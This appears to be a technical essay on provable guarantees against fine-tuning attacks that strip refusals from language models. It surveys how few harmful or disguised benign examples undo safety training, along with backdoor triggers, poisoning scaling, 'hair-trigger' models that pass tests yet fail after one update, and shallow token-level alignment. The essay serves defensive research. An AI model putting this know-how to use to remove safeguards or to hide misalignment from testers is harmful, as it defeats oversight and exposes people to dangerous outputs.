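# Stability guarantees against fine-tuning that undoes safety training

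## What would a guarantee against fine-tuning attacks have to say?

A stability guarantee against harmful fine-tuning is a proof that a limited number of bad training examples cannot make a language model stop refusing harmful requests. The idea draws on older work in differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the result of a computation, and in certified defences against data poisoning, which bound the damage that tampered training data can do to a classifier. Neither was developed to protect refusals, so a guarantee for chatbots needs a careful definition of what must be proved.

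Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In the usual supervised form, the trainer supplies prompts paired with desired answers. Google Cloud describes its own service as adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and those answers. Companies use fine-tuning to make a general model better at one job, such as classifying or summarising documents.

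Safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. A developer trains a raw model on examples of good answers and then on human preferences between answers, and the model learns, among other things, to refuse requests for, say, weapon-making instructions. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes how companies that sell fine-tuning then run a second, much lighter round of training on a file the customer uploads, without repeating the expensive preference training. The provider assumes that the refusals will survive, but often they don't. In experiments from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fine-tuning on 400 conversations removed freshly trained safety behaviour even when all the conversations were harmless.

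### Measuring refusal

The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. To measure it, researchers give the model a fixed list of requests and pass each answer to a judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, another language model with a scoring rubric, or a person. Hossain and colleagues count any answer without a refusal keyword as a successful attack, and they also have a small OpenAI model rate answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

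At the low attack success rates a certificate would cover, the measured rate depends heavily on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges over the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Part of the spread is error (one classifier flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs), and part is disagreement about whether to count an answer that doesn't refuse but couldn't hurt anyone. The choice of judge can also change which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude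 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

So "a compliance rate of at most 5%" means little until someone names the judge and the cutoff. A proof can still use any judge fixed in advance, but the threshold it establishes applies only to that judge.

### Who controls the data, and who controls the training

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), sorts attackers by access. Some inject training data, some edit weights, some distribute poisoned adapters (small add-on weight files), and some upload data to a fine-tuning service. For a proof, the useful way to sort them is by their control over the data and over the algorithm.

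| Attacker | Who controls the data | Who controls the algorithm | What a proof must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a dataset | Provider, except for k examples | Provider | Every choice of those k examples |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Attacker | Provider | Every dataset the service accepts |
| Holder of downloaded weights | Attacker | Attacker | Every dataset and every training method the attacker can afford |

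The contributor adds k hostile examples to a dataset that the provider trains on, perhaps one scraped from the web or gathered from users. The provider chooses everything else, and can add noise, limit the influence of single examples or split the data. Proofs usually assume this attacker knows a lot. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, assume an attacker who knows the model's architecture, the full dataset, the order of training and every setting.

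For the customer, k is the size of the whole dataset, so no trusted majority of examples outweighs the hostile ones. The provider still picks the loss function and the number of steps. OpenAI is closing this route. It stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to the service on May 7, 2026, and will end new jobs for its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models.

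Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without going through a provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the safeguards of such open-weight models as much easier to remove, by fine-tuning among other means. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposed a formal condition for this setting, based on the number of training steps. A model has strong resistance if a chosen measure of harmfulness stays below a threshold however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if crossing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. The paper also urged researchers to find bounds on the number of samples needed to undo a defence. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that no existing method for resisting such training came with a theoretical guarantee.

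Some services don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Customers of Thinking Machines' *Tinker* supply the data and write the loss function and training loop. The company runs "the exact computation you specified" on its hardware, and customers can download the resulting weights. A proof should treat these customers like holders of weights, because a provider that added its own noise or caps would no longer be running the computation they specified.

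### The certificate

Let D be the clean dataset and A the fine-tuning procedure, which starts from a fixed safety-trained model. Let B_k(D) be the set of all datasets that differ from D by at most k added, changed or removed examples. For a fine-tuned model θ, write c(θ) for its compliance rate, with the judge and the source of test prompts fixed beforehand. A certificate with threshold τ is then a proof that

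E[c(A(D′))] ≤ τ for every D′ in B_k(D),

where E is the average over everything random in training and in answering. The certified radius is the largest k for which the proof goes through. If the clean run has a compliance rate of 2%, a certificate with τ = 5% and k = 10 means that no ten hostile examples, however clever, can push the expected rate above 5%. Eleven might be harmless too. The radius is a lower bound on what an attack needs, and the true breaking point may lie well above it.

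The closest published precursor is *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019), which studies much simpler models. Its attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the distribution of the training noise, but not the noise actually drawn, and picks a dataset within k changes of D to minimise an expected cost. If the cost is the model's refusal rate, a lower bound on the expected cost the attacker can achieve is exactly the certificate above.

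Because D belongs to B_k(D), τ can never be lower than the compliance rate of the clean run. If harmless fine-tuning brings the rate to 8%, nobody can certify 5%. The provider never sees D, only the possibly tampered D′, but if D′ is within k changes of D, then D is also within k changes of D′. A proof that covers every dataset within k changes of D′ therefore covers D as well. A procedure that ignores its data and returns the model unchanged satisfies the certificate for every k, so the definition also needs to require that the model still learns the task. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists this requirement as an optional condition called trainability.

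Published radii also need converting to common units before they can be compared. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count an altered example as two changes, one removal and one insertion, while Ma and colleagues count it as one. A radius of nine in Levine and Feizi's units therefore covers nine inserted examples but only four altered ones.

Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between stable and valid outputs, which is useful for refusals. An output is stable if no hostile dataset can change it, and valid if no hostile dataset can turn it into one of a listed set of harmful outputs. A model that switches from "Sorry, I cannot help" to another polite refusal has changed its output without doing harm, so stability is stricter than safety requires. A bound on the compliance rate is closer to validity.

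Without a proof, developers can still fine-tune a model, measure how often it complies with harmful requests, and discard it if it fails. This catches crude attacks but can miss a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger that testers have no reason to try. A certificate can cover backdoors because its argument applies to any fixed set of prompts, including those with the trigger, provided the clean run would refuse them.

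### What the average hides

The first thing E averages over is training noise. The provider will ship only one model, and an expected compliance rate of 5% is consistent with a one-in-twenty chance that this model answers every harmful request. For a single run, that rate guarantees only that the chance of getting a model that answers half or more of the harmful requests is at most 10%. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by making training deterministic. They sort the examples and fix the random seeds, so the same set of data always yields the same model.

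Answers also vary because a language model normally samples its words. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful prompts twenty times each, across five random seeds and four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received different labels on different tries. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% of answers complied fully and another 10.9% complied partially, so counting partial compliance would nearly triple the rate. If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, the probability of at least one success in twenty independent tries is about 64%, and a bound on single answers does not rule this out.

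The choice of test prompts also adds uncertainty. Wan and colleagues' annotator found a rate of 4.2% for one model, or 22 answers out of 520, and the usual 95% interval around that figure runs from roughly 2.8% to 6.3%. A theorem about the expected rate over all prompts of some kind is subject to this uncertainty once someone plugs in a measured clean rate.

An average over prompts can also hide which prompts fail. A 5% failure rate might mean that the model answers every harmful request one time in twenty, or that it always answers five requests in a hundred, perhaps the five most harmful. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that a limit on average degradation still permits severe degradation on a fixed share of prompts. They propose limiting that share directly, and in their main experiments they allow a marked drop in the probability of the safe answer on at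 most 5% of safety examples. I expect a strong certificate to take this form, but their method doesn't provide one, because it corrects the gradient steps of a particular run and doesn't guarantee anything about every dataset within k changes.

### Which training run the proof protects

A guarantee applies to the procedure that trains on the hostile data. Safety training turns a set of human preferences H into a model θ₀. Fine-tuning turns θ₀ and a dataset D into the model that people use. Attackers can tamper with H or with D, and guarantees against each kind of tampering need separate proofs.

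A fair amount of theory concerns H, and the threat is real. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) showed that poisoned feedback can plant a trigger that unlocks harmful answers to any prompt. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds calibrated randomness to a standard form of preference training to protect the privacy of individual preference records. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) bounds how far preference training falls short of the best achievable result when the labels are privatised or an attacker has corrupted a fraction of them. Ghitu and Wicker state that their certificates for safety training cover manipulation of preference datasets.

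None of this limits a later fine-tuning run. Suppose safety training satisfies differential privacy, and compare two models whose preference data differ in one record. The privacy guarantee makes the models hard to tell apart, and they remain so after any further processing, including fine-tuning both on the same hundred hostile examples. Both may then answer every harmful request, even though the guarantee still holds.

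Some defences do prepare θ₀ for D, by hardening the model during safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two of them and finds a trade-off with no single winner on Llama-2-7B, but its evidence is experimental. A certificate against the contributor's attack has to come from the procedure that takes D as input, with θ₀ only as a fixed starting point.

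There are three known ways to get such a proof. The provider can add random noise during training, so that k examples cannot shift the probability of any outcome by much. It can limit how far k examples can move the weights, then bound how much refusal can change over that distance. Or it can train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine their outputs by vote, so that an added example can corrupt only one vote.

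## How few examples have been enough to weaken refusal?

The best-known count is ten examples. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of one of OpenAI's GPT models by fine-tuning it on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs, for less than $0.20.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100 harmful pairs each and measured their compliance with 330 harmful requests before and after, using a classifier as judge. The compliance rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.5% to 95.5%, that of Llama 2 7B from 0% to 95.2%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 0% to 96.4%. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B complied more often before fine-tuning, at 23.6% and 12.1%, and ended at about 98%. Using 1,000 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate only slightly more, to 99.4%. Most of the damage to these models therefore occurs within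 100 examples.

In those runs the hostile examples made up the whole dataset, as they can for a customer of a fine-tuning service. A contributor's examples have to compete with other people's data. To cover that case, Zhang and colleagues added harmful pairs to three ordinary tasks, with these compliance rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Task data | Clean run | 100 harmful examples added | 500 added | 1,000 added |
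|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 93.6% | 96.4% | 98.8% |
| Database queries (SQL Create) | 18.5% | 96.7% | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 30.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The ordinary data offered almost no protection. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so if the run used all of them, harmful examples made up 1.3% of the dataset. The model scored 84.7% on the maths task when trained with the harmful examples and 84.9% without them, so a provider that tested only that task would not have noticed a problem. When Zhang and colleagues planted a backdoor, Llama answered 92.7% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and 12.4% of those that didn't.

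*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested fine-tuning attacks that each used 400 conversations and varied how many were harmful. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no harmful help) to 1 (full harmful help), so the results are average scores, not compliance rates. Before the attack, Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its original safety training, averaged 0.11 on 40 harmful requests. It averaged 0.86 after fine-tuning on a dataset with 80 harmful conversations, and 0.82 when all 400 were harmful.

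### Damage from harmless data

The same Llama model barely changed after fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, with an average score of 0.12. In other experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusal much more.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 randomly chosen examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. Llama's compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. A second public collection gave similar results. Extra safety training beforehand lowered both models' rates to 0%, but fine-tuning raised them again. Llama's rose to 85.7% when the extra training had used 256 examples, and to 59.6% when it had used about 10,000.

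Most other measurements are milder. In the table above, training on harmless task data alone raised Llama's rate from 1.5% to between 7.6% and 30.9%, and training on database queries raised GPT-4.1's from 0% to 12.4%. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, included plain fine-tuning on harmless data as a baseline. After it, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B handled safely fell from 92% to 79% on the list of 330 requests that Guo, Chen and colleagues also used. On another list, it fell from 79% to 35%, so the choice of test requests can matter as much as the choice of judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, call the damage from ordinary harmless data comparatively modest in their setting.

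The 75.4% figure probably reflects rough training. The same run cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and few providers would ship a model that had lost so much. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on database queries, its MMLU score barely changed and its compliance rate rose to 15.4%. For a carefully run service, a rise of about 5 to 30 percentage points from harmless data looks more typical than one of 70.

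A certificate also can't guarantee a rate lower than the one left by fine-tuning on harmless data alone. If a clean run on dialogue summaries ends at 30.9%, the provider would have to repair that damage before it could certify a limit of 10% against even one hostile example.

Training examples meant to weaken refusal can also look harmless. Guo, Xu and colleagues altered 1,000 Alpaca examples without adding any harmful content. After training on them, Llama 3.1 8B handled 39% of the 330 requests safely, compared with 79% after plain fine-tuning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from handling 97% safely to 52% after training on a larger set of the same kind. A filter that removes harmful text before training would probably miss most of these examples.

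### What counts as one example

A certificate counts distinct examples in the dataset. The damage depends on how training uses them, and several things besides the count affect that.

Repetition is the most obvious reason so few examples can be enough. Qi and colleagues trained on each of their ten examples several times. The effect of repetition is easiest to see when fine-tuning restores refusal. Zhang and colleagues took the Llama 3.1 8B model whose compliance rate had risen to 95.5% after training on 100 harmful examples, and fine-tuned it for ten passes on a single safe example, a question with a polite refusal. The compliance rate fell to 0%. There were no other examples to dilute the effect, but the result shows that ordinary fine-tuning puts no useful cap on the influence of a single example.

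The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, has a similar effect. Ten examples at a high rate can move a model further than a hundred at a low one. It also matters which weights the provider trains. When Guo, Chen and colleagues used their 100 harmless examples to train a small adapter and left the original weights alone, Llama's compliance rate ended at 2.4%, lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, the rate reached 44.8%, so the adapter raised the number of examples needed but did not remove the problem. The training schedule can also change a result. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), one adjustment to the schedule made two existing defences perform substantially worse but did not affect the paper's own defence.

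In the Microsoft study *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to remove refusals from a range of open models with a single training prompt, though each model learned from many sampled answers to it. The number of prompts is an especially poor measure of how much training took place in reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. Whoever controls the grader also controls what the model learns, even if the number of hostile prompts is bounded.

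Examples also differ in length. In the 400-conversation attacks, the 80 harmful conversations were 20% of the dataset but only 7% of the text the model learned to produce, because the harmless conversations were longer. A defence that limits the influence of each conversation would treat both kinds alike, while one that limits the influence of each word would allow the longer, harmless conversations more influence.

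Some papers report only the share of hostile samples, not the number. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* reports a compliance rate of 51.5% when 5% of the samples were hostile and 31.8% when 1% were. One percent is 10 examples in a dataset of 1,000 but 1,000 examples in a dataset of 100,000, so a share must be multiplied by the dataset size before it can be used as a radius.

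### Does the number grow with the dataset or the model?

The evidence mostly suggests that clean data does not dilute hostile data, so an attacker would not need more hostile examples to affect a model trained on a larger dataset. That would make the number of hostile examples a more natural unit than their share of the dataset.

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a small test in which harmful samples made up a fixed proportion of the user data. Under plain fine-tuning, the share of harmful answers rose from 16% with 1,000 samples to 63% with 2,500, which suggests that the proportion isn't all that matters. The larger dataset presumably also meant more training steps, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of harmful samples.

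Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the data far more cleanly, though for a different attack. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

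That setting differs from an attack on refusal because the models had no safety training to undo, and gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than broad compliance with harmful requests. The trigger is also absent from ordinary text, so extra clean data provides little training signal against the response, which may be why dilution had so little effect. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training afterwards. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

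Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to the contributor's attack. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. This is still a backdoor and not a general loss of refusal, since both the attack and the training data preserved refusals on requests without the trigger. But it's the best evidence that a contributor to a large fine-tuning dataset needs roughly the same number of examples as a contributor to a small one.

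The distribution of poisoned examples across training steps also matters. In the language-switching experiment, attacks that put many poisoned examples in the same step needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour.

There is less evidence on model size, and none of it suggests that larger models are safer. Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, so an advantage from one could have hidden a disadvantage from the other. They cite Bowen and colleagues (2024), who concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Guo, Xu and colleagues used their altered examples to attack open models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and three commercial models, and the safety score fell by about 50 points on average. The newest commercial models in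 these experiments date from 2025, and none of the experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026.

If an attacker needs about the same number of hostile examples whatever the size of the dataset, a guarantee stated as a percentage of the data gives little protection when the dataset is small. Suppose a provider could guarantee refusals as long as no more than 0.1% of the data was hostile. That would cover 100 hostile examples in a dataset of 100,000, but only one in a dataset of 1,000.

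### What an attack does to a claimed radius

One successful attack is enough to refute a certificate. When Zhang and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with 100 harmful examples added, the compliance rate ended at 93.6%. This rules out a guarantee that the procedure keeps compliance at or below 10% for every set of 100 added examples. It also rules out the same guarantee for any larger radius, because the larger set of allowed datasets contains this one. The radius for that procedure is therefore at most 99, and probably much lower.

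This argument has a small statistical gap, because the certificate limits an average over training runs and the attack may have been one lucky run. If the true average were 10%, a single run would reach 93.6% or above with a probability of at most 10/93.6, or about 11%, and three independent runs would all do so with a probability of at most about 0.1%. Repeating the experiment a few times can therefore close the gap.

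The cap applies only to the procedure that was attacked. Qi and colleagues' result shows that ordinary fine-tuning of the GPT model they tested, starting from an empty dataset, has a radius of at most nine at any threshold their attack exceeded. It doesn't limit the radius of a procedure that adds noise or splits the data among several models. To cap the radius of such a procedure, someone has to attack it directly with examples chosen for its weaknesses.

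A failed attack proves nothing about the radius, because it tests only one of an enormous number of possible choices of k examples, and small differences between choices can matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues built two sets of harmless-looking examples with the same answers and almost the same questions, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each. The model then answered 5% of harmful requests with one set and 69% with the other, so anyone who had tried only the first set could easily have concluded that the procedure was safe. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test requests.

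## Why does ordinary safety training come with no bound?

Ordinary fine-tuning does not limit how far one example can move a model's weights. At each step, the trainer takes a batch of B examples and computes a gradient for each, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would make that example's answer more likely. The trainer then changes the weights by the average of these gradients times the learning rate η. An example whose gradient has length G therefore contributes a change of length ηG/B each time it appears in a batch. A stability proof needs an upper bound on G, which ordinary training does not impose.

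In practice G varies widely. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradient at Llama 3 8B's output layer for different target answers to four harmful prompts. A stock refusal produced a gradient of length 58.56, an unrelated fixed sentence 54.37, and a safe answer written for the particular prompt 7.34. The prompts and weights were the same, so the choice of target text alone changed the gradient's length eightfold. The targets to which the model gave the lowest probability produced the largest gradients. A safety-trained model also gives harmful answers low probability, so a hostile example can start with a large gradient because the model refuses well.

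Many trainers clip the average gradient of the batch, which caps the length of each step. One example can still set most of the step's direction if its gradient is much longer than the others.

### Two models with the same answers

Safety training also has no term for what later training will do. In its supervised form, it chooses the weights θ that minimise the average of

−log p_θ(refusal | harmful prompt).

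This quantity depends only on the probabilities the model produces at θ. Two models with identical outputs get the same score, even if one of them would stop refusing after the next training step.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that such pairs exist. It starts from a list O of forbidden input-output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a useful answer. A model is statically aligned if it never produces a forbidden output. It is robustly aligned for a dataset V if it also produces none after one gradient step of any size on V. Real fine-tuning usually takes many steps, so this is a lenient test.

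The theorem covers any non-empty O and V, apart from some degenerate cases. For a model that passes every test of its outputs, there is another model that gives the same output on every input and produces a forbidden output after one step on V. The dataset V can be harmless and have nothing to do with O. Even with unlimited queries, a tester cannot tell the two models apart, so no black-box test (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify that a model will stay aligned after an update.

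The proof relies on surplus parameters, which let many different sets of weights compute the same function but respond differently to training. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂. For any invertible matrix A, replacing the two factors with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂A leaves their product, and therefore every output, unchanged. But the gradient for each factor depends on the other factor, so the next update is different.

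A model with two weights shows the effect. Let f(x) = w₂w₁x, and take one step with learning rate 0.01 on a single example with input 1 and target 0, using half the squared error as the loss. If both weights are 1, the step moves each to 0.99, and the output for input 1 falls from 1 to 0.98. If w₂ is 10 and w₁ is 0.1, the model starts with the same outputs, but the same step moves w₂ to 9.999 and w₁ to 0, so the model then outputs 0 for every input.

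With two or more hidden units, A leaves enough freedom to set the output for one chosen input to any value. Setting the outputs for m inputs at once requires more than m + 1 hidden units, so a layer 4,096 units wide allows up to 4,094 outputs to be set. This is the basis for the claim that hidden misalignment can grow linearly with surplus parameters, and without limit as models get larger. The proof also requires the number of features feeding into the layer to grow.

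The theorem proves less than the headline claim. It uses squared error, although Bakman and colleagues expect the argument to extend to other losses. It covers only updates to the last two linear layers, and it shows how to steer numerical outputs, not sentences. The matrix A also depends on V and the step size. For each update, the theorem gives a model that behaves the same beforehand but fails afterward, which is a weaker result than finding one model that fails after every update.

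### Building a fragile model

To test the idea on language models, Bakman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B both to answer well at their current weights and to answer badly after one gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They did this separately for refusal, honesty and privacy. The refusal test used AdvBench, a list of 500 harmful requests that were not used in training, and the classifier Llama Guard judged the answers. The honesty test counted correct answers to trivia questions. The privacy test measured how well the model recalled facts it was supposed to have forgotten about fictitious authors.

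| Model | Compliance rate, before → after | Trivia accuracy, before → after | Recall of private facts (0 to 1), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 2.5% → 2.7% | 58.8% → 58.2% | 0 → 0 |
| Llama, fragile | 4.6% → 91.5% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 0 → 1 |
| Mistral, ordinary | 14.8% → 19.1% | 63.5% → 67.2% | 0.125 → 0.15 |
| Mistral, fragile | 5.2% → 95.6% | 61.4% → 12.6% | 0 → 1 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral model looked safer than the ordinary one.

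The trap did not depend on the exact 32 examples. A step on different Alpaca examples raised the fragile Llama's compliance rate to 90.6%, and a step on Dolly, another instruction dataset, raised it to 77.7%, but a step on GSM8K maths problems left it at 7.7%. The construction also failed at a learning rate ten times smaller, where the models already answered about half of the AdvBench requests before any update.

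To test the claim about size, the researchers made Llama memorise random sequences that would become likely only after an update. A sequence counted as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 after it. The researchers varied the number of trainable weights by changing the rank of a small adapter from 2 to 16, and the number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion to the number of trainable weights.

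None of this shows that ordinary safety training produces such models. The ordinary models in the table barely changed, and Bakman and colleagues don't claim that hair-trigger failures arise in standard training, though they think milder forms may. Their fragile language models also don't behave exactly like safe ones, so a broad enough set of prompts might expose them. They reply that whoever builds such a model can train it on the prompts of any known benchmark.

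The theorem doesn't rule out inspecting the weights either. In the two-weight example, anyone who can read the weights sees 10 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1. A provider can also run the update and test the result, although this checks only one dataset at a time. A certificate therefore can't rely only on a record of good refusals at θ₀, however long. Its proof must also use the weights or some property of the fine-tuning procedure.

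### How thin the margin is in ordinary models

Ordinary models survived that single harmless step, but they don't survive many harmful ones, and much of the evidence on why points to the first few words of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their raw versions on harmful answers, token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word), and found that the two differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. Safety-trained Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The raw model answered 68.6% of those requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they started a safety-trained model off with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, compliance rose from near zero to over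 50%.

If refusal depends on the opening of a response, an attack only has to change that part. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful examples, its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss, the gradients and the change in the model's predictions were all largest at the first few tokens.

One explanation for this shallowness is that training rarely covers responses that begin harmfully. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for what it would write after one.

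*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) includes a theorem about the gradients late in a refusal. Suppose that, beyond some point in the refusal, the raw model already gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. At those later positions, the gradient of its predicted probabilities has a norm below C√(2ε), where C is an upper limit on how strongly the weights affect the scores behind those probabilities. For example, once "I cannot" is in place, the raw model can finish the sentence unaided, so training has little left to correct. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2C. But Lyu and colleagues describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text, and at ε = 0.5 the limit is C, which restricts nothing. I think the theorem helps explain why these gradients tend to be small, but that its numerical limit is of little use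 for real models.

Later work mostly agrees that the problem is real and shows that training can reduce it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces it to strong gradients on early tokens and a weakening signal on later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe answers at each token position in three models. Between positions 20 and 100, a standard form of preference training scored 3.3 on average, and a staged version scored 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. Its design has the model assess the request before deciding, and most of the difference from the unaligned model then falls around that decision instead of on the opening words.

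Deeper refusal makes it harder to trick a model with a forced opening, but it doesn't bound what fine-tuning can do to the deeper tokens. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, says deep safety alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* offers a related explanation based on the wording of refusals. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions opened with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for harmless instructions appeared in about 1% of answers. In training, models learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues conclude that stock refusals are outliers, easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they have little connection to the rest of what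 the model does.

One proposed remedy is to train on safe answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. This lowered the compliance rate both before and after further fine-tuning, but the rate still rose sharply. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 49.3% to 74.8% if it had learned stock refusals, and from 28.8% to 58.7% if it had learned the tailored answers. Mistral 7B's rate rose from 23.9% to 86.5% with stock refusals and from 10.5% to 70.1% with tailored answers, an almost equally large rise. So most of the fragility seems to come from something other than the wording of the safe answers.

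### Why a provider can't simply lock the safety weights

If a separate part of the network controlled refusal, a provider could freeze that part and let customers train the rest. Two findings about whether refusal is separate in this way seem at first to conflict.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues restored a damaged model's refusals with one safe example. They split the example's gradient for each weight matrix into independent directions and ranked them by strength. Across four models, the strongest 20 directions, out of thousands, held 86% to 95% of the gradient's energy (its squared length). A correction confined to 20 directions was enough to restore refusal. The strongest directions were also nearly opposite to those of harmful training, which helps explain why a few examples can strengthen or weaken refusal. Recovery took at most ten passes over the safe example, whether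 the model had been trained on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

Some of the concentration is unavoidable because one example's gradient for a given weight matrix can't have more independent directions than the example has tokens, and these refusals were only a sentence or two long. The comparison across examples is better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main directions for a single refusal overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 with those of the gradient averaged over 256 refusals, though some overlap is expected because the refusals share so much wording.

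Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether such directions are specific to safety. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the raw weights from the safety-trained weights and extracted the strongest directions of the difference. If these directions were specific to safety, removing them from a later update should remove the harm and keep the useful learning intact.

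They fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. For Qwen2.5 7B, this raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and the average harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.30 to 1.96. As they removed more of the safety directions from the update, both accuracy and harmfulness fell. Removing random directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate but reduced accuracy less. Comparing whole updates gave no better candidate for the safety directions, because the update from harmful training overlapped more with the update from maths training than with the one from safety training.

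The two findings are compatible because a few directions can be enough to change refusal, and ordinary learning can rely on the same directions. Freezing them would then limit both the attacker and the customer. Ponkshe and colleagues tested only linear subspaces, so a more complicated structure might still separate refusal from ordinary learning. No one can currently identify a set of weights and prove that refusals will survive as long as those weights stay fixed.

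### What defences offer instead

Most proposed defences come with measurements against particular attacks. Two from 2026 show how far this can go.

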